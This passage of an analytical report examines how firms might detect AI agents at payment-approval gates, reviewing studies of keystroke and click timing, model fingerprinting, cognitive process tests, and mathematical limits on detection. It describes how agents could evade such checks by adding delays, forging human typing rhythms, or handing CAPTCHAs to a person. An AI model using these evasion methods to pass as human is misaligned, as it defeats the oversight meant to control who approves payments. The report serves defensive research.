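| Skyvern | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms | Keystrokes for up to 20 characters, the rest all at once |
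| Browser Use | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms | Keystrokes |
| Manus | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms | Keystrokes |
| Claude for Chrome | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms | All at once; keystrokes only when told to type |
| ChatGPT Agent | – | 66.6 ms | Pasted with a keyboard shortcut |
| Comet | – | 3.0 ms | Pasted |
| Atlas | – | – | Pasted |

The hold times for ChatGPT Agent and Comet come from keyboard shortcuts, since neither typed letter by letter.

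Adding the two averages gives about 218 ms per character for the students, or 11 seconds for a 50-character comment. Manus would need 2.7 seconds and Claude less than a tenth of a second. The students' gaps also had a standard deviation of 79 ms, compared with less than 1 ms for every agent that typed. People often press the next key before releasing the last one, but the classifier worked without a feature for this overlap.

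Averages for individual agents can still look human. ChatGPT Agent held its keys for 66.6 ms on average, and its hold times varied more than the students', because it kept the control key down while it pressed V. A detector that measured only hold times might have missed it. But the agent was pasting the text, and it sometimes used the Windows and Linux shortcut in a browser that reported running on a Mac.

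When an agent clicked, the page received one movement event at the target, followed by the press and release of the button. The students' pointers produced a continuous stream of movement events on the way to the target. The agents' sessions lacked the aimed movement that Fitts's law describes. A manager who taps "approve" on a phone or selects it with the keyboard leaves no pointer path either, so a missing path is suspicious only when the approver is using a mouse.

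Some features were less helpful for telling agents from students. The students pressed the delete key about as often as Manus and Skyvern did. ChatGPT Agent scrolled farther and for longer than the students, while most of the other agents moved the page in short, sudden jumps.

### How far the FP-Agent result reaches

The study had too few people to establish that the false positive rate is practically zero, despite the F1 score of 0.9994. A fifth of 546 sessions is about 109, and even if the classifier got all of them right, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 2.7% (at 95% confidence, treating the sessions as independent). The sessions were not really independent, because each student contributed several. An approval gate needs a rate well below 2%, so a firm would have to test many more people before relying on such a detector. Everyone in this study was an undergraduate,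 so further tests should include older people, slow typists and people who use assistive technology.

The classifier also did worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score from behavior alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for the shop and 0.63 for the flight booking. With browser fingerprints added, the score stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. These scores again cover all eight classes, so they don't show how many of the new errors confused a person with an AI.

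This weakness matters less for an approval gate than for a detector meant for the whole web. A firm controls its own approval page, which rarely changes, so it can record people using the page and its own agents operating a test copy. Training on those recordings would match the conditions of the original experiment, in which the classifier had been trained on both the task and the agents.

Observation time is a harder limit, because the score from behavior alone took about three minutes to level off, and the score from both kinds of features took about one minute. In the invoice example, the page was open for 21 seconds.

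Wang and colleagues also tested Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites and sells bot detection. They turned on both of the AI bot controls in its free plan and sent all seven agents to the website. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six finished their tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of bots that identify themselves, so Cloudflare probably did not use behavior to block it. The comparison is therefore between a classifier trained on these seven agents and a free service that relied heavily on agents identifying themselves. It shows that some widely available protection was poor in early 2026, but not that commercial behavioral detection fails.

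The result is also dated, because Cloudflare has since introduced a product that does use behavior, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models for agents to run on. Wang and colleagues fixed the versions of the two open-source agents but could not do the same for the commercial ones, which their makers can update at any time. None of the seven agents appeared to be trying to avoid detection. The researchers expect an arms race in which agents become more humanlike and these features lose some of their value.

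### Identifying the model from its timing

In a second study from May 2026, *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues tested whether a website that already knows its visitor is an AI agent can also identify the language model controlling it. They gave 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, up to 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. All the models used the same automation software, which showed them screenshots and carried out their actions. A script on each page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes, from which the researchers calculated 41 features.

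The classifier's average F1 was between 73% and 79%, depending on the set of tasks. Guessing among 14 models would be right about 7% of the time. The paper's headline figure of 96% is the score for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. The lowest score for any model was 45%.

Timing carried most of the information. The most useful features included how much the gaps between events varied, the average gap between clicks, and the time before the model's first action. These gaps include the time spent observing the page, reasoning and acting, so the study cannot distinguish a model that writes slowly from one that writes a lot.

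The researchers tested whether the classifier had learned to recognize the servers, using three models they could run themselves and two programs to serve them. A classifier trained on sessions from one program still scored 0.83 to 0.84 on sessions from the other. They did not vary the hardware or its location, which could also affect the gaps. The classifiers failed almost completely when the researchers changed the automation software, which raises the question of what such detectors recognize.

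Adding random delays between an agent's actions made a classifier trained on normal sessions much less accurate. But when Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained it on delayed sessions, it recovered most of its accuracy by giving more weight to where the agents clicked and which kinds of keys they pressed. Chat bots that disguised one kind of evidence also left others in place.

More capable models were not noticeably harder to identify either. Across the 14 models, the correlation between accuracy on a set of research questions and how easily the classifier recognized them was 0.14, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the questions correctly, while the weakest model answered 3% and was one of the easiest to recognize. With so few models, this analysis could have missed a moderate relationship.

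The study included no people, so it has no false positive rate for humans and cannot show that a detector would tell the manager from an agent. For an approval gate, it is useful in a narrower case, where a firm suspects its own agent of approving the $8,200 invoice. The firm has many of that agent's past sessions, all produced with the same automation software, and could compare the approval session with them, which is easier than recognizing an arbitrary AI agent.

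The comparison would work less well for an agent the firm has never encountered. When the researchers left one model out of training and tested whether the classifier could flag it as unfamiliar, the AUC was above 0.60 for most models, only somewhat better than guessing. For Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was included in training, the AUC fell below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. The classifier also needed about 100 events to come close to its full accuracy. Its average F1 was 0.27 after 10 events and 0.56 after 50.

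### Reports from companies that sell detection

Security companies have far more data than the university researchers, and a commercial interest in showing that detection works. One of them, HUMAN Security, reported that Comet, Claude and Atlas made up about 85% of the AI agent traffic it recorded in June 2026. Wang and colleagues tested all three, so their small selection accounted for most of the agent traffic the company detected. But the company can count only the agents it recognizes, so its total leaves out any that passed for people.

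Cloudflare began releasing its newer product, Precursor, on July 13, 2026, about two months after the FP-Agent study (Cloudflare, *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection*, 2026). Writing for the company in *Introducing Precursor*, Elmore and Wolters explain that a script tracks pointer movement, typing rhythm and changes of focus throughout a visit, without recording which keys the visitor presses. The script also checks these signals against each other; for example, keystrokes should arrive only while the cursor is in a text field.

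Elmore and Wolters argue that software can briefly look human and pass a single test, but that keeping this up for a whole session is much harder and more expensive. Their argument is plausible and fits the results from the chat rooms. But they give no error rates, so readers can't tell how often Precursor is right.

*Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* (Lee and Elmore) reports Cloudflare figures of 206 million Precursor evaluations in 24 hours across more than 73,000 website zones. It also reports that behavior often shifts from human to agent and back within one session, for instance when a shopper browses a store and then lets an assistant handle the checkout. Nobody has confirmed who was acting in those sessions, but if the pattern is real, it supports checking behavior at the moment of approval. A manager could log in, read some messages and then hand the session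 to an assistant, which a check at login would miss.

Akamai, a content delivery company whose products include tools for managing AI agents, published its own study in 2026. The study used only mouse events, and agents produce very few of them. To handle this, the researchers used a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and treated each mouse event like a word in a sentence. A transformer can compare every event with every other, so it can learn from the order and combination of events even when a sequence is short. This makes the approach more relevant to a brief approval than one that needs three minutes of activity.

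In the agent sessions, the pointer appeared in one place, went directly to another and clicked. Gaps of two to three seconds often separated bursts of mouse activity, which Akamai attributes to the agent's "thinking". This explanation fits the cycle of reading, writing and acting. At the speeds in the earlier example, a model that writes 120 to 220 tokens before each action would pause for about that long.

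The model's false positives are more worrying for an approval gate. Akamai found that the people the model wrongly flagged had usually visited a page, clicked one link and left. These short, direct sessions looked like an agent's. A manager who opens a familiar request from a notification, clicks "approve" and goes back to work would leave the same kind of record. Akamai expects that giving the model the average and spread of the gaps between events would correct some of these errors, but a visit with a single click has very few gaps to measure.

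## The case that patterns of thinking expose AI agents

An agent's developer can change how it types and moves the pointer without changing the model that makes its decisions, so some researchers study the decisions instead. They argue that an AI can give the same answers as a person but reach them differently. The difference shows in what the AI chooses, in what order, and in which mistakes it makes. These patterns could remain even if every click and keystroke looked natural.

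*What 40 real shoppers and their AI doubles revealed*, from the online study recruitment company Prolific, compares shoppers with AI agents that were each modeled on one of them. The agents matched the shoppers' decisions about whether to buy with an F1 score of 0.9. But the two groups' sequences of actions overlapped by only about 11%, and just 1.3% of the pairs chose the same product. Two people with the same budget would also browse differently, so part of this gap isn't due to AI.

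A detector needs patterns that most people share, and cognitive psychologists have spent decades looking for them. They use measures of how someone did a task, such as the order of choices, rather than whether the answer was right. This report calls these measures process features. Many of them reflect human limits. For example, people can hold only a few items in mind at once, whereas a language model can have a whole list in its context window.

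Schug and Lake (2026), in *Are they human?*, tested online participants and language models on serial recall, which involves repeating a list in order. Analyzing the results with a model of human memory distinguished the two groups, even when the researchers had instructed the language models to imitate human memory limits. Unlike a CAPTCHA, which stops working once machines can solve it, a test for human limits can keep working as machines improve, though a machine might learn to make human mistakes.

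### The Process Turing Test

*Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, May 2026) tested the idea on 30 short tasks. It called its method the Process Turing Test, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether its answers pass for a person's.

Most of the tasks came from cognitive psychology, including mental rotation, recalling digits and the Stroop task, where people name the ink color of a word that may spell a different color. The set also included image CAPTCHAs. Each task had at most ten trials and took less than a minute. The researchers recruited 100 people through Prolific and kept data from 97. They also collected 50 runs each from OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On each trial, the model received a screenshot and returned an answer, which a program turned into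 a click or key press.

The agents and the people performed about equally well on the CAPTCHAs. But the two groups clicked the tiles in different orders and differed in how often they changed direction and how often they selected too many tiles.

The performance of people and agents was statistically indistinguishable on 13 of the 30 tasks. For each task, the researchers trained a classifier to separate people from agents. On those 13 tasks, the classifiers had a mean AUC of 0.88 with process features and 0.55 with performance alone. On the other 17, the mean AUCs were 0.87 and 0.80.

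The contrast between 0.88 and 0.55 is less impressive than it looks. The researchers chose the 13 tasks because performance did not distinguish the groups, so an AUC near 0.5 for performance was almost guaranteed. The classifier also had only one performance measure per task but usually several process features, some of which were accuracy scores, such as accuracy on easy and hard trials. The 0.88 is the important result because it shows that people and agents can reach equal scores in very different ways.

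An AUC of 0.88 is still low for an approval gate. If the scores of people and agents followed normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with that AUC would catch about 35% of agent approvals at a false positive rate of 2%. In a year with 9,500 approvals by people and 500 by agents, it would catch about 174 of the agent approvals and wrongly flag 190 of the human ones.

The classifiers also had an easier task than a firm would face, because they were trained and tested on runs from the same three models. All three models now have successors, and the AUC does not measure how well the classifiers would recognize a new model. Three of the paper's four authors work for a company named Proof of Human, which gives them an interest in the result. The fourth, Thomas Griffiths, is at Princeton.

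### Ten choices from four decks

The Iowa Gambling Task shows what a process feature measures. A player chooses ten times among four decks of cards, A to D, and wins or loses money each time. C and D are less risky, but the player has to discover this. The table compares two invented players in a simplified version where A and B always lose and C and D always win.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
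| Choices | C D A C C D B D D C | A B C D C C C C C C |
| Wins | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Stickiness (repeats the last deck) | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Win-stay (repeats a deck after a win) | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Lose-shift (changes deck after a loss) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Learning slope (share of C and D in the last five choices minus the first five) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Deck entropy (how evenly the choices spread) | 1.72 bits | 1.36 bits |

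The scores are identical, but player 2 tries every deck once and then settles on C, while player 1 keeps switching. A person could play either way, so the classifier has to learn which combinations are more common among people. The measurements are also rough because there are only ten choices. Stickiness can take only ten values, and one different choice can change several features.

Most of the features in the battery, including all of those in the table, do not involve time. They describe choices, errors, or how accuracy changes with difficulty. The exceptions include slowing after an error and the time spent aiming a slingshot. A faster server would change the pauses between an agent's clicks but leave most of this evidence unchanged.

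Rmus and colleagues measured the distance between each model and people with Cohen's d, the number of standard deviations between two averages. They reported the mean distance across features for the four decks and two other tasks, card sorting and information sampling. In card sorting, the player has to infer a hidden rule that changes without warning. In information sampling, the player pays to uncover numbers before judging which of two rows has the higher values.

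| Model | Four decks | Card sorting | Information sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.32 | 0.48 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 1.38 | 1.26 |

Each model behaved fairly similarly to people on one task, and that task was different for each model. A firm that used only one of the three tasks could therefore have trouble detecting the model that behaves like a person on it.

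### What happened when models adapted

The researchers used the same three tasks to test adaptation because they could present these tasks as text. They compared the ordinary models with five that they had tuned themselves and with Centaur, which other researchers had trained on more than 10 million human decisions. They then used a new classifier to predict whether each run came from a person.

| Models | Mean distance from people | Runs judged human |
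|---|---|---|
| Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini | 1.07 to 1.65 | 0% to 8% |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% |
| Tuned on people's choices in the task | 0.40 | 42% |
| Tuned on the task's process features | 0.22 | 66% |
| Tuned on process features, judged on features left out of the tuning | 0.36 | 39% |
| Tuned on process features, judged on other tasks | 0.66 | 20% |

Tuning on a task's process features made the models look much more human on that task, but most of the gain did not carry over to other tasks. The smallest of the five had a distance of 0.86 before any tuning. Under the same normal-distribution assumption, a single feature at a distance of 0.22 would give an AUC of about 0.56, and one at 0.66 would give about 0.68.

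However, average distance from people is an imperfect guide to detection. Of the five models tuned on process features, the one farthest from people, at 0.40, passed as human most often, in 90.5% of its runs. The distance compares only the average of each feature, while a classifier can use how the features vary and combine.

In the blog post *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, Agrawal, one of the study's four authors, accepts that the gap disappears when a model has full information about the features and the detector, but defends the method because the gap returns when the model has no information about how it will be evaluated. A firm that put the same card game on every approval page would lose this advantage. It would have to keep changing the tasks and collect new data from people to establish what is normal for each one. Rmus and colleagues suggest generating tasks automatically,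 which would make new tasks easier to produce but would not supply the human data.

### Human patterns in other experiments

In October 2026, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, published *CogArena*, a broader test of which human patterns agents reproduce (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They had four inexpensive models complete ten psychology experiments in a browser, ten times each. In sessions where the pattern could be tested, the agents always preferred saving more people in moral dilemmas, but never showed the human ability to recognize pictures seen earlier (0 of 25 sessions).

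In the study, agents reproduced human patterns that also count as good performance in 31% of testable cases. They reproduced preferences and biases, which don't count as good performance, in 66%, so asking approvers about their preferences would be a poor way to detect agents. Agents reproduced patterns in response times, such as responding faster on easy trials, in only 30 of 217 cases.

Some of these gaps will probably close as models improve, because a model that fails to recognize a picture is just performing badly. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, showed more of the human patterns than the four cheaper ones did on average. This is weak evidence against Agrawal's claim that more capable models are not becoming more human, because GPT-5.6 Sol completed each experiment only once. Single sessions were often misleading, since in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and task, the same model showed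 none of the testable human patterns in some sessions and at least a hint of them in others. No people completed this version of the experiments, so the study has no false positive rate.

In *Of Bots and Men*, Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues at Utrecht University ran an agent through an existing reading experiment designed for people. The experiment used a maze task, where the reader builds a sentence by repeatedly choosing between a word that fits and one that does not. The researchers asked the agent to respond like a human, with realistic response times and about 95% accuracy.

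The agent's average accuracy and response times closely resembled people's, but its timing within sentences differed. People slow down at the end of a sentence, and the agent slowed down more. It also did not slow down at a point in complex sentences where people do. This evidence is still based on timing, but it depends on which words cause a delay.

A detector trained only on human data caught every agent run, but its precision was 0.35, so about two-thirds of its flags were wrong. Adding a classifier trained on both people and agents raised precision to 1 without missing any agent runs. When the researchers told the agent to behave more like a human on every measure they used, recall fell to 0.9 and precision stayed at 1.

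This is encouraging for a firm that has records of agents at work. A firm with only human records would have to rely on something like the first detector. The entropy tests in chat rooms worked well with human data alone, but the bots there were much cruder.

Unusual behavior had already misled some of the same researchers. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suspected that several of their 39 participants were bots because their response times lacked the usual skew or trial-to-trial correlation. The psychologist Andrey Chetverikov replied that unusual response times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the group accepted that its response-time markers could not establish that bots were present.

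Agents can also reproduce some established patterns. In *An AI agent can complete the Attention Network Test*, an agent's three attention scores, which compare response times across types of trial, fell within the range of scores from 796 people. But the distribution of the agent's response times still had two peaks, and each response time was unusually strongly correlated with the next.

### AI in studies meant for people

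Researchers who pay people for their own answers in online studies may receive an AI's instead, and approval gates have a similar problem. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes participants who use a model for help with some answers and others who let an agent complete the whole study. A manager might likewise follow an AI's recommendation or give an AI their login. The review also describes people who behave differently because they expect AI to be involved.

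In a pilot study by the same researchers, 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. Some of the answers obviously came from a language model, though the copying and pasting does not prove that all of these participants used AI. The main study added several checks. Paste-blocking software recorded attempts to copy or paste by 4.7% of participants, and 1.6% repeated a word hidden in white text. On Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which rates how human a visitor's behavior looks, 2.7% scored low. The checks rarely flagged the same people. Of the 16 who repeated the hidden word, only two had low reCAPTCHA scores. A few participants passed the checks but gave identical, nonsensical answers.

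The version published the following year, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), suggests tasks that probe cognitive processes as one defense. It predicts that the protection will be temporary unless researchers keep updating the tasks.

AI agents can also contaminate the human data that detectors learn from. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) applied five checks to respondents from seven platforms. The share who failed at least one check ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on the platform that drew on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of 211 people tested in person. Rmus and colleagues recruited through Prolific, so contamination probably affected at most a handful of their 97 participants. A firm could avoid the problem by collecting its comparison data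 in person.

The best single check in that study was typing, which flagged none of the people tested in person and all of the commercial agents that worked without human help. The second best was a question that exposes an AI by inviting a superhuman answer, which fits the argument that machines can be too good. The checks never caught one custom agent, whose designer knew them all. That agent took 22.5 minutes on average and cost $6.23 to run, in a survey that paid $1. This would deter someone who completes surveys for money, but not someone who wants an $8,200 invoice approved.

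### A short task inside the invoice approval

A firm could put one of the tasks from the Process Turing Test on the approval page. If the task took 45 seconds, a manager who handles 20 requests a day would spend 75 minutes a week on it. With an AUC of 0.88, the task would miss most agents at a false positive rate of 2%. The extra time might be acceptable for a few large payments, but hardly for routine ones.

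A manager may also lose patience by the eighteenth card game of the day and choose cards differently from a fresh volunteer. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes researchers who consider careless people a bigger problem for online studies than bots. One of them blames frustrating, boring surveys.

Using a separate game also leaves a gap that better features cannot close. Rilla and colleagues note that agents can hand control back to a person when they meet a CAPTCHA. A manager who has delegated approvals to an agent could play the game and then let the agent handle the invoice. The detector would correctly identify a human player, but the AI would still approve the payment.

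The firm could instead measure how the approver reviews the invoice. The page might hide the supplier, the amount, the bank details and the purchase order until the approver clicks on each one. The service could then record which fields the approver opened, in what order, and whether an unusual amount led to more checking. This would take only a few seconds, and an agent that passed the task to a person would have to let that person do part of the review.

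But four fields allow only 65 different records, from opening nothing to opening all four in any order. A careful manager and an agent might both open everything from top to bottom, while a manager who knows the supplier might open nothing. The most similar task in the Process Turing Test is information sampling, where GPT-5 was hardest to tell from people as measured by average distance.

A written reason for the approval would provide more evidence. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, compared 360 survey runs by nine agent set-ups with answers from 3,242 people. Free-text answers separated every set-up from people by a wide margin, much more clearly than timing or ratings did. Respondents gave associations with the phrase "artificial intelligence" and explained their own expertise, which leaves more room for individuality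 than explaining why an invoice was approved. A short reason would take the manager little time, but either a person or an agent could write "matches the purchase order". If the manager asked an AI to tidy up a longer explanation, the text might look like an agent's even though the manager had made the decision.

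## The case that human timing can be imitated

Skeptics of behavioral evidence accept that the agents of early 2026 were easy to recognize. They argue that those agents differed from humans because of how developers happened to build them, and that software can copy human timing once someone designs it to. If the copy is good enough, no detector can tell it from real human timing, no matter how much data the firm has or how clever its method is.

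### A limit on every detector

Suppose a firm knew exactly how long people and agents take to approve requests. These figures are invented.

| Response time | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | 30% | 20% |
| 10 to 30 seconds | 30% | 40% |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 20% | 30% |
| Over 60 seconds | 20% | 10% |

With a single response time to go on, the best strategy is to flag the ranges in which agents are more common, from 10 to 60 seconds. This catches 70% of agents and wrongly flags 50% of people. The difference between the two rates, 0.2, is the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions. The general definition is

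TV(P, Q) = largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

where P is the distribution for agents, Q is the distribution for people, and A is any set of outcomes that a detector might flag. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

A result called Le Cam's lemma connects TV to accuracy. The proof in Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 27* starts with a fair coin that decides which distribution a sample comes from, here people or agents. A detector that flags the set A makes a mistake when a person's response falls inside A or an agent's falls outside it. Its error rate is therefore

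½ [Q(A) + 1 − P(A)] = ½ [1 − (P(A) − Q(A))]

The detector's error is lowest when P(A) − Q(A) reaches its maximum, which is the total variation distance (TV). If the approver is equally likely to be a human or an agent, no detector can have an accuracy above ½ + TV/2. For a TV of 0.2, that limit is 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

People and agents rarely answer equally often at an approval gate, but the same reasoning gives a limit for any mix. Recall minus the false positive rate cannot exceed TV. If TV is 0.2 and the false positive rate is 2%, recall is at most 22%, and it can be much lower. In the table, the response times that most suggest an agent are 30 to 60 seconds, and agents take that long only 1.5 times as often as people. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of human approvals would catch 3% of agent approvals, or 15 of the 500 in a year.

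AUC has a matching upper limit of ½ + TV − TV²/2. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) concludes that when TV is below 0.2, the best possible detector has an AUC below 0.7. The paper is about AI-written text, but the same mathematics applies to clicks and keystrokes. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) explains that the overlap between human and AI text is a property of the observation itself, so a better algorithm cannot remove it.

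The value of TV has to be measured, because the mathematics does not supply it. In the 2023 paper, estimates of TV for text fell as language models improved. This trend may not extend to clicks, because language models are trained on human writing but nothing comparable trains an agent to move a pointer like a person. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that more capable models were not noticeably harder to identify from their actions. The skeptics' argument is therefore strongest when someone deliberately makes an agent imitate people.

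Defenders can also collect more responses. According to *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), if two distributions differ at all, the TV between series of independent samples from them approaches 1 as the series get longer. For the distributions in the table, a bound in the Carnegie Mellon notes puts the best detector's error below 11% after 100 responses and about 1% after 200. This assumes that the responses are independent, that they all come from the same party, and that the firm knows both distributions exactly. More responses do not help if an imitator matches the human distribution completely.

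### Why a slow answer proves little

Slowness is the easiest part of human timing to imitate. An agent that could approve the $8,200 invoice in 3.8 seconds can also wait and approve it after 21, but no person can read a 200-word request in three seconds. If an answer depends on the whole text and arrives within three seconds, a machine probably read the request. If it arrives after a minute, the reader could have been a person or a machine.

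Distance-bounding protocols, which check how far away a device is, rely on a similar asymmetry. *GDB* (2010) describes the basic step, in which one device sends a challenge and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply after 100 nanoseconds must come from within 15 meters. The other device can appear farther away by delaying its reply, but it cannot appear closer, because it cannot answer a challenge before receiving it.

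The imitation game included delay from the start. In a sample dialogue in Turing's 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the respondent pauses for about 30 seconds before giving the sum of two five-digit numbers, and the answer is wrong by 100. The pause and the mistake look human, but a machine could produce both.

All three security experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a report on detecting AI systems that operate outside human control, also doubted that timing could be a primary sign, because an AI could easily counter it. One added that an agent that doesn't need to be fast might work at a human pace without any intention to deceive. The report concludes that timing may still catch unsophisticated systems. The experts' doubts are the judgment of three people about a threat with no confirmed cases, so they carry less weight than an experiment would.

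### A speed test that admits only agents

Some online services are meant only for AI agents, and their operators may want to keep people out. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACAPTCHA*, designed a test for this purpose, which works like a CAPTCHA in reverse:

1. The server sends a technical story, on average about 500 words long, with a question that has a short answer, such as a batch code.
2. The visitor has 15 seconds to return the correct answer.
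3. Two more rounds follow. Their stories refer back to the earlier ones, so the visitor also has to remember what came before.

Xu and colleagues calculated the minimum time a person would need for each round as

T = L/5 + 0.35 + A/0.9 seconds

where L is the length of the story and A is the length of the answer, both in tokens. The three terms cover reading, deciding and typing. For an average story of 682 tokens and an answer of 10, the total is about 148 seconds. In 20 trial sessions, Anthropic's Claude Code took a median of 7.1 seconds per round, about 21 times faster.

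No people took the test, so the human figure comes entirely from the model. A real person might skim the story for the batch code instead of reading every word. Xu and colleagues tried to prevent this by scattering the important facts and adding misleading preliminary conclusions, but only a trial with people could show whether that works. The margin is wide, though, since someone who needed only a third of the calculated time would take 49 seconds.

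The test was harder for the agent than its speed suggests. Twenty complete sessions would have produced 60 rounds, but the researchers recorded only 47, so at least seven sessions must have ended before the third round. The paper attributes some early endings to wrong answers.

An approval gate cannot use this test in reverse to admit only people. If the firm rejected every answer that arrived in less than 148 seconds, an agent could wait 148 seconds before answering. The firm could still learn something from an agent that doesn't try to hide. If an account correctly answers a question about a 500-word contract after seven seconds, a machine has almost certainly read the contract. Even then, the manager may be at the keyboard, using an assistant that summarizes documents.

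An agent can add delays to match a slower person, but people are sometimes faster. In Woods and colleagues' letter task, people pressed the right button after about 550 ms. An agent whose model needs 800 ms to produce its first token could not react that quickly. A firm could use such a task to rule out that agent, but not an agent with a fast enough model or a simpler program written to recognize the letters.

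### What waiting does not reproduce

Someone who reads requests takes much longer over 2,000 words than over 200. If an agent waits about as long for both, each delay may look reasonable alone, but the two together do not. Similar delays are weaker evidence of an agent at an approval gate than in a reading experiment, because a manager who approves requests without reading them may also take the same time for both.

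The order of response times also contains information. Shuffling a list of a manager's response times would preserve their average, spread and skew but remove any links between one response and the next. An agent that drew each delay independently from the manager's own distribution would also lack those links, so its total variation distance from the manager would be zero for a single response but not for a series.

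Software that only waits before clicking also produces no pointer movement. To imitate a person's movement toward the button, it has to generate a whole path that fits the page, which is harder than choosing one delay.

A detector can therefore catch software that only waits. Skeptics expect better imitators to reproduce these patterns too, and several groups tested this in 2026.

### Twelve imitations of human typing

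*QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (Lotto, Marchiori and Conti, 2026) studied USB devices that pose as keyboards and type commands into a computer. Its detector had to determine whether the typing was human without knowing who should be typing. An approval gate could face the same problem if it prompted the manager for a written comment but had no earlier sample of their typing.

The study used 18,816 human typing sessions from three existing datasets. The researchers compared each session with synthetic versions that had the same keys in the same order but artificial timing, so the detector could not learn from differences in the text. The detector received only the hold times and the gaps between keys. They used 15,053 sessions for training and 3,763 for testing, and kept each human session in the same set as its synthetic versions. They did not check whether any person's sessions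 appeared in both sets, and such overlap may have made the test somewhat easier.

The twelve imitators fell into three families. The simplest produced timings with little or no structure. A more advanced family used statistical models in which the timing of each key depended on the keys before it. These models were fitted to data from the person whose session they imitated. The most sophisticated imitators were neural networks trained on human typing.

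The researchers trained a separate detector on each of twelve imitators. After 70 keystrokes, every detector had an AUC above 0.9 on the imitator it was trained on, but detectors often did much worse on other imitators. The researchers therefore trained detectors on several mixtures of imitators, including a mixture of four, and tested them on all twelve.

| Family | Imitators | AUC after 70 keystrokes |
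|---|---|---|
| Little or no structure | 5 | Above 0.9 for three, about 0.71 for two |
| Statistical models | 5 | Above 0.9 for four, 0.887 for one |
| Neural networks | 2 | Above 0.9 for both |

More sophisticated imitators were not always harder to detect. Timings with no links between successive keys were trivial to detect. Adding a little structure reduced the detector's AUC to about 0.71, but it did better against the statistical models and neural networks. Lotto and colleagues conclude that covering different timing structures in training matters more than the complexity of the imitator.

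Even this explanation is incomplete, because the detector was trained on one of the two hardest imitators. The researchers suggest that covering several kinds of imitation with a fixed amount of training data weakens the detector against each. A firm that wants one detector for every possible agent may face the same trade-off.

The results do not support the strongest version of the skeptics' argument. When the researchers trained a detector specifically for each imitator, every AUC was above 0.9. An AUC that high requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.55 between imitated and human typing, so no imitator had come close to reproducing human typing. In the two cases with an AUC of about 0.71, the mixed detector missed a difference that the specially trained detectors found.

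The study is weaker evidence that the detector would work in practice. If the detector's scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.9 would mean a recall of about 40% at a false positive rate of 2%, and an AUC of 0.71 would mean about 10%. The detector was also much less accurate with 10 keystrokes than with 70, and clicking "approve" involves no keystrokes. Lotto and colleagues did not run the imitations through real USB devices or measure false alarms among people at work. The synthetic sessions followed the text of human sessions, so the study tests timing but not an AI agent's choices.

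### Imitation against other detectors

Other experiments in 2026 were less favorable to detectors. Condrey's *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (January 2026) reported that classifiers that perfectly separated people from plain automation accepted at least 99.8% of forged typing rhythms as human. *Turing Test on Screen* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, April 2026) found that classifiers caught unmodified phone agents almost every time. When the agents imitated people, some single-feature rules did little better than guessing, but classifiers that combined features still caught most agents. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, November 2026) found that a web agent passed all the checks in its benchmark when it imitated several signals, but not when it imitated only one.

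Condrey and QUACK trained their classifiers differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Condrey trained on human typing and plain automation and introduced forgeries only in the test, whereas Lotto and colleagues included imitators in the training data. If a firm trains its detector only on ordinary agents, its test results might look perfect, but the detector would be in the same position as Condrey's classifiers once somebody starts to imitate the firm's managers.

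### How well the defenses work

Condrey's claim covers only detectors that rely on keystroke timing and explicitly excludes systems that challenge the user. A challenge changes what the detector observes, so it can also change the TV. Schnell compares a detector that receives a finished text with Turing's interrogator, who can ask another question after a surprising answer. Each way of choosing questions produces its own distributions for people and machines, and the interrogator can look for the way that gives the largest TV. If the interrogator can choose questions based on earlier answers, they can do at least as well as with the best fixed list, because they could always use that list.

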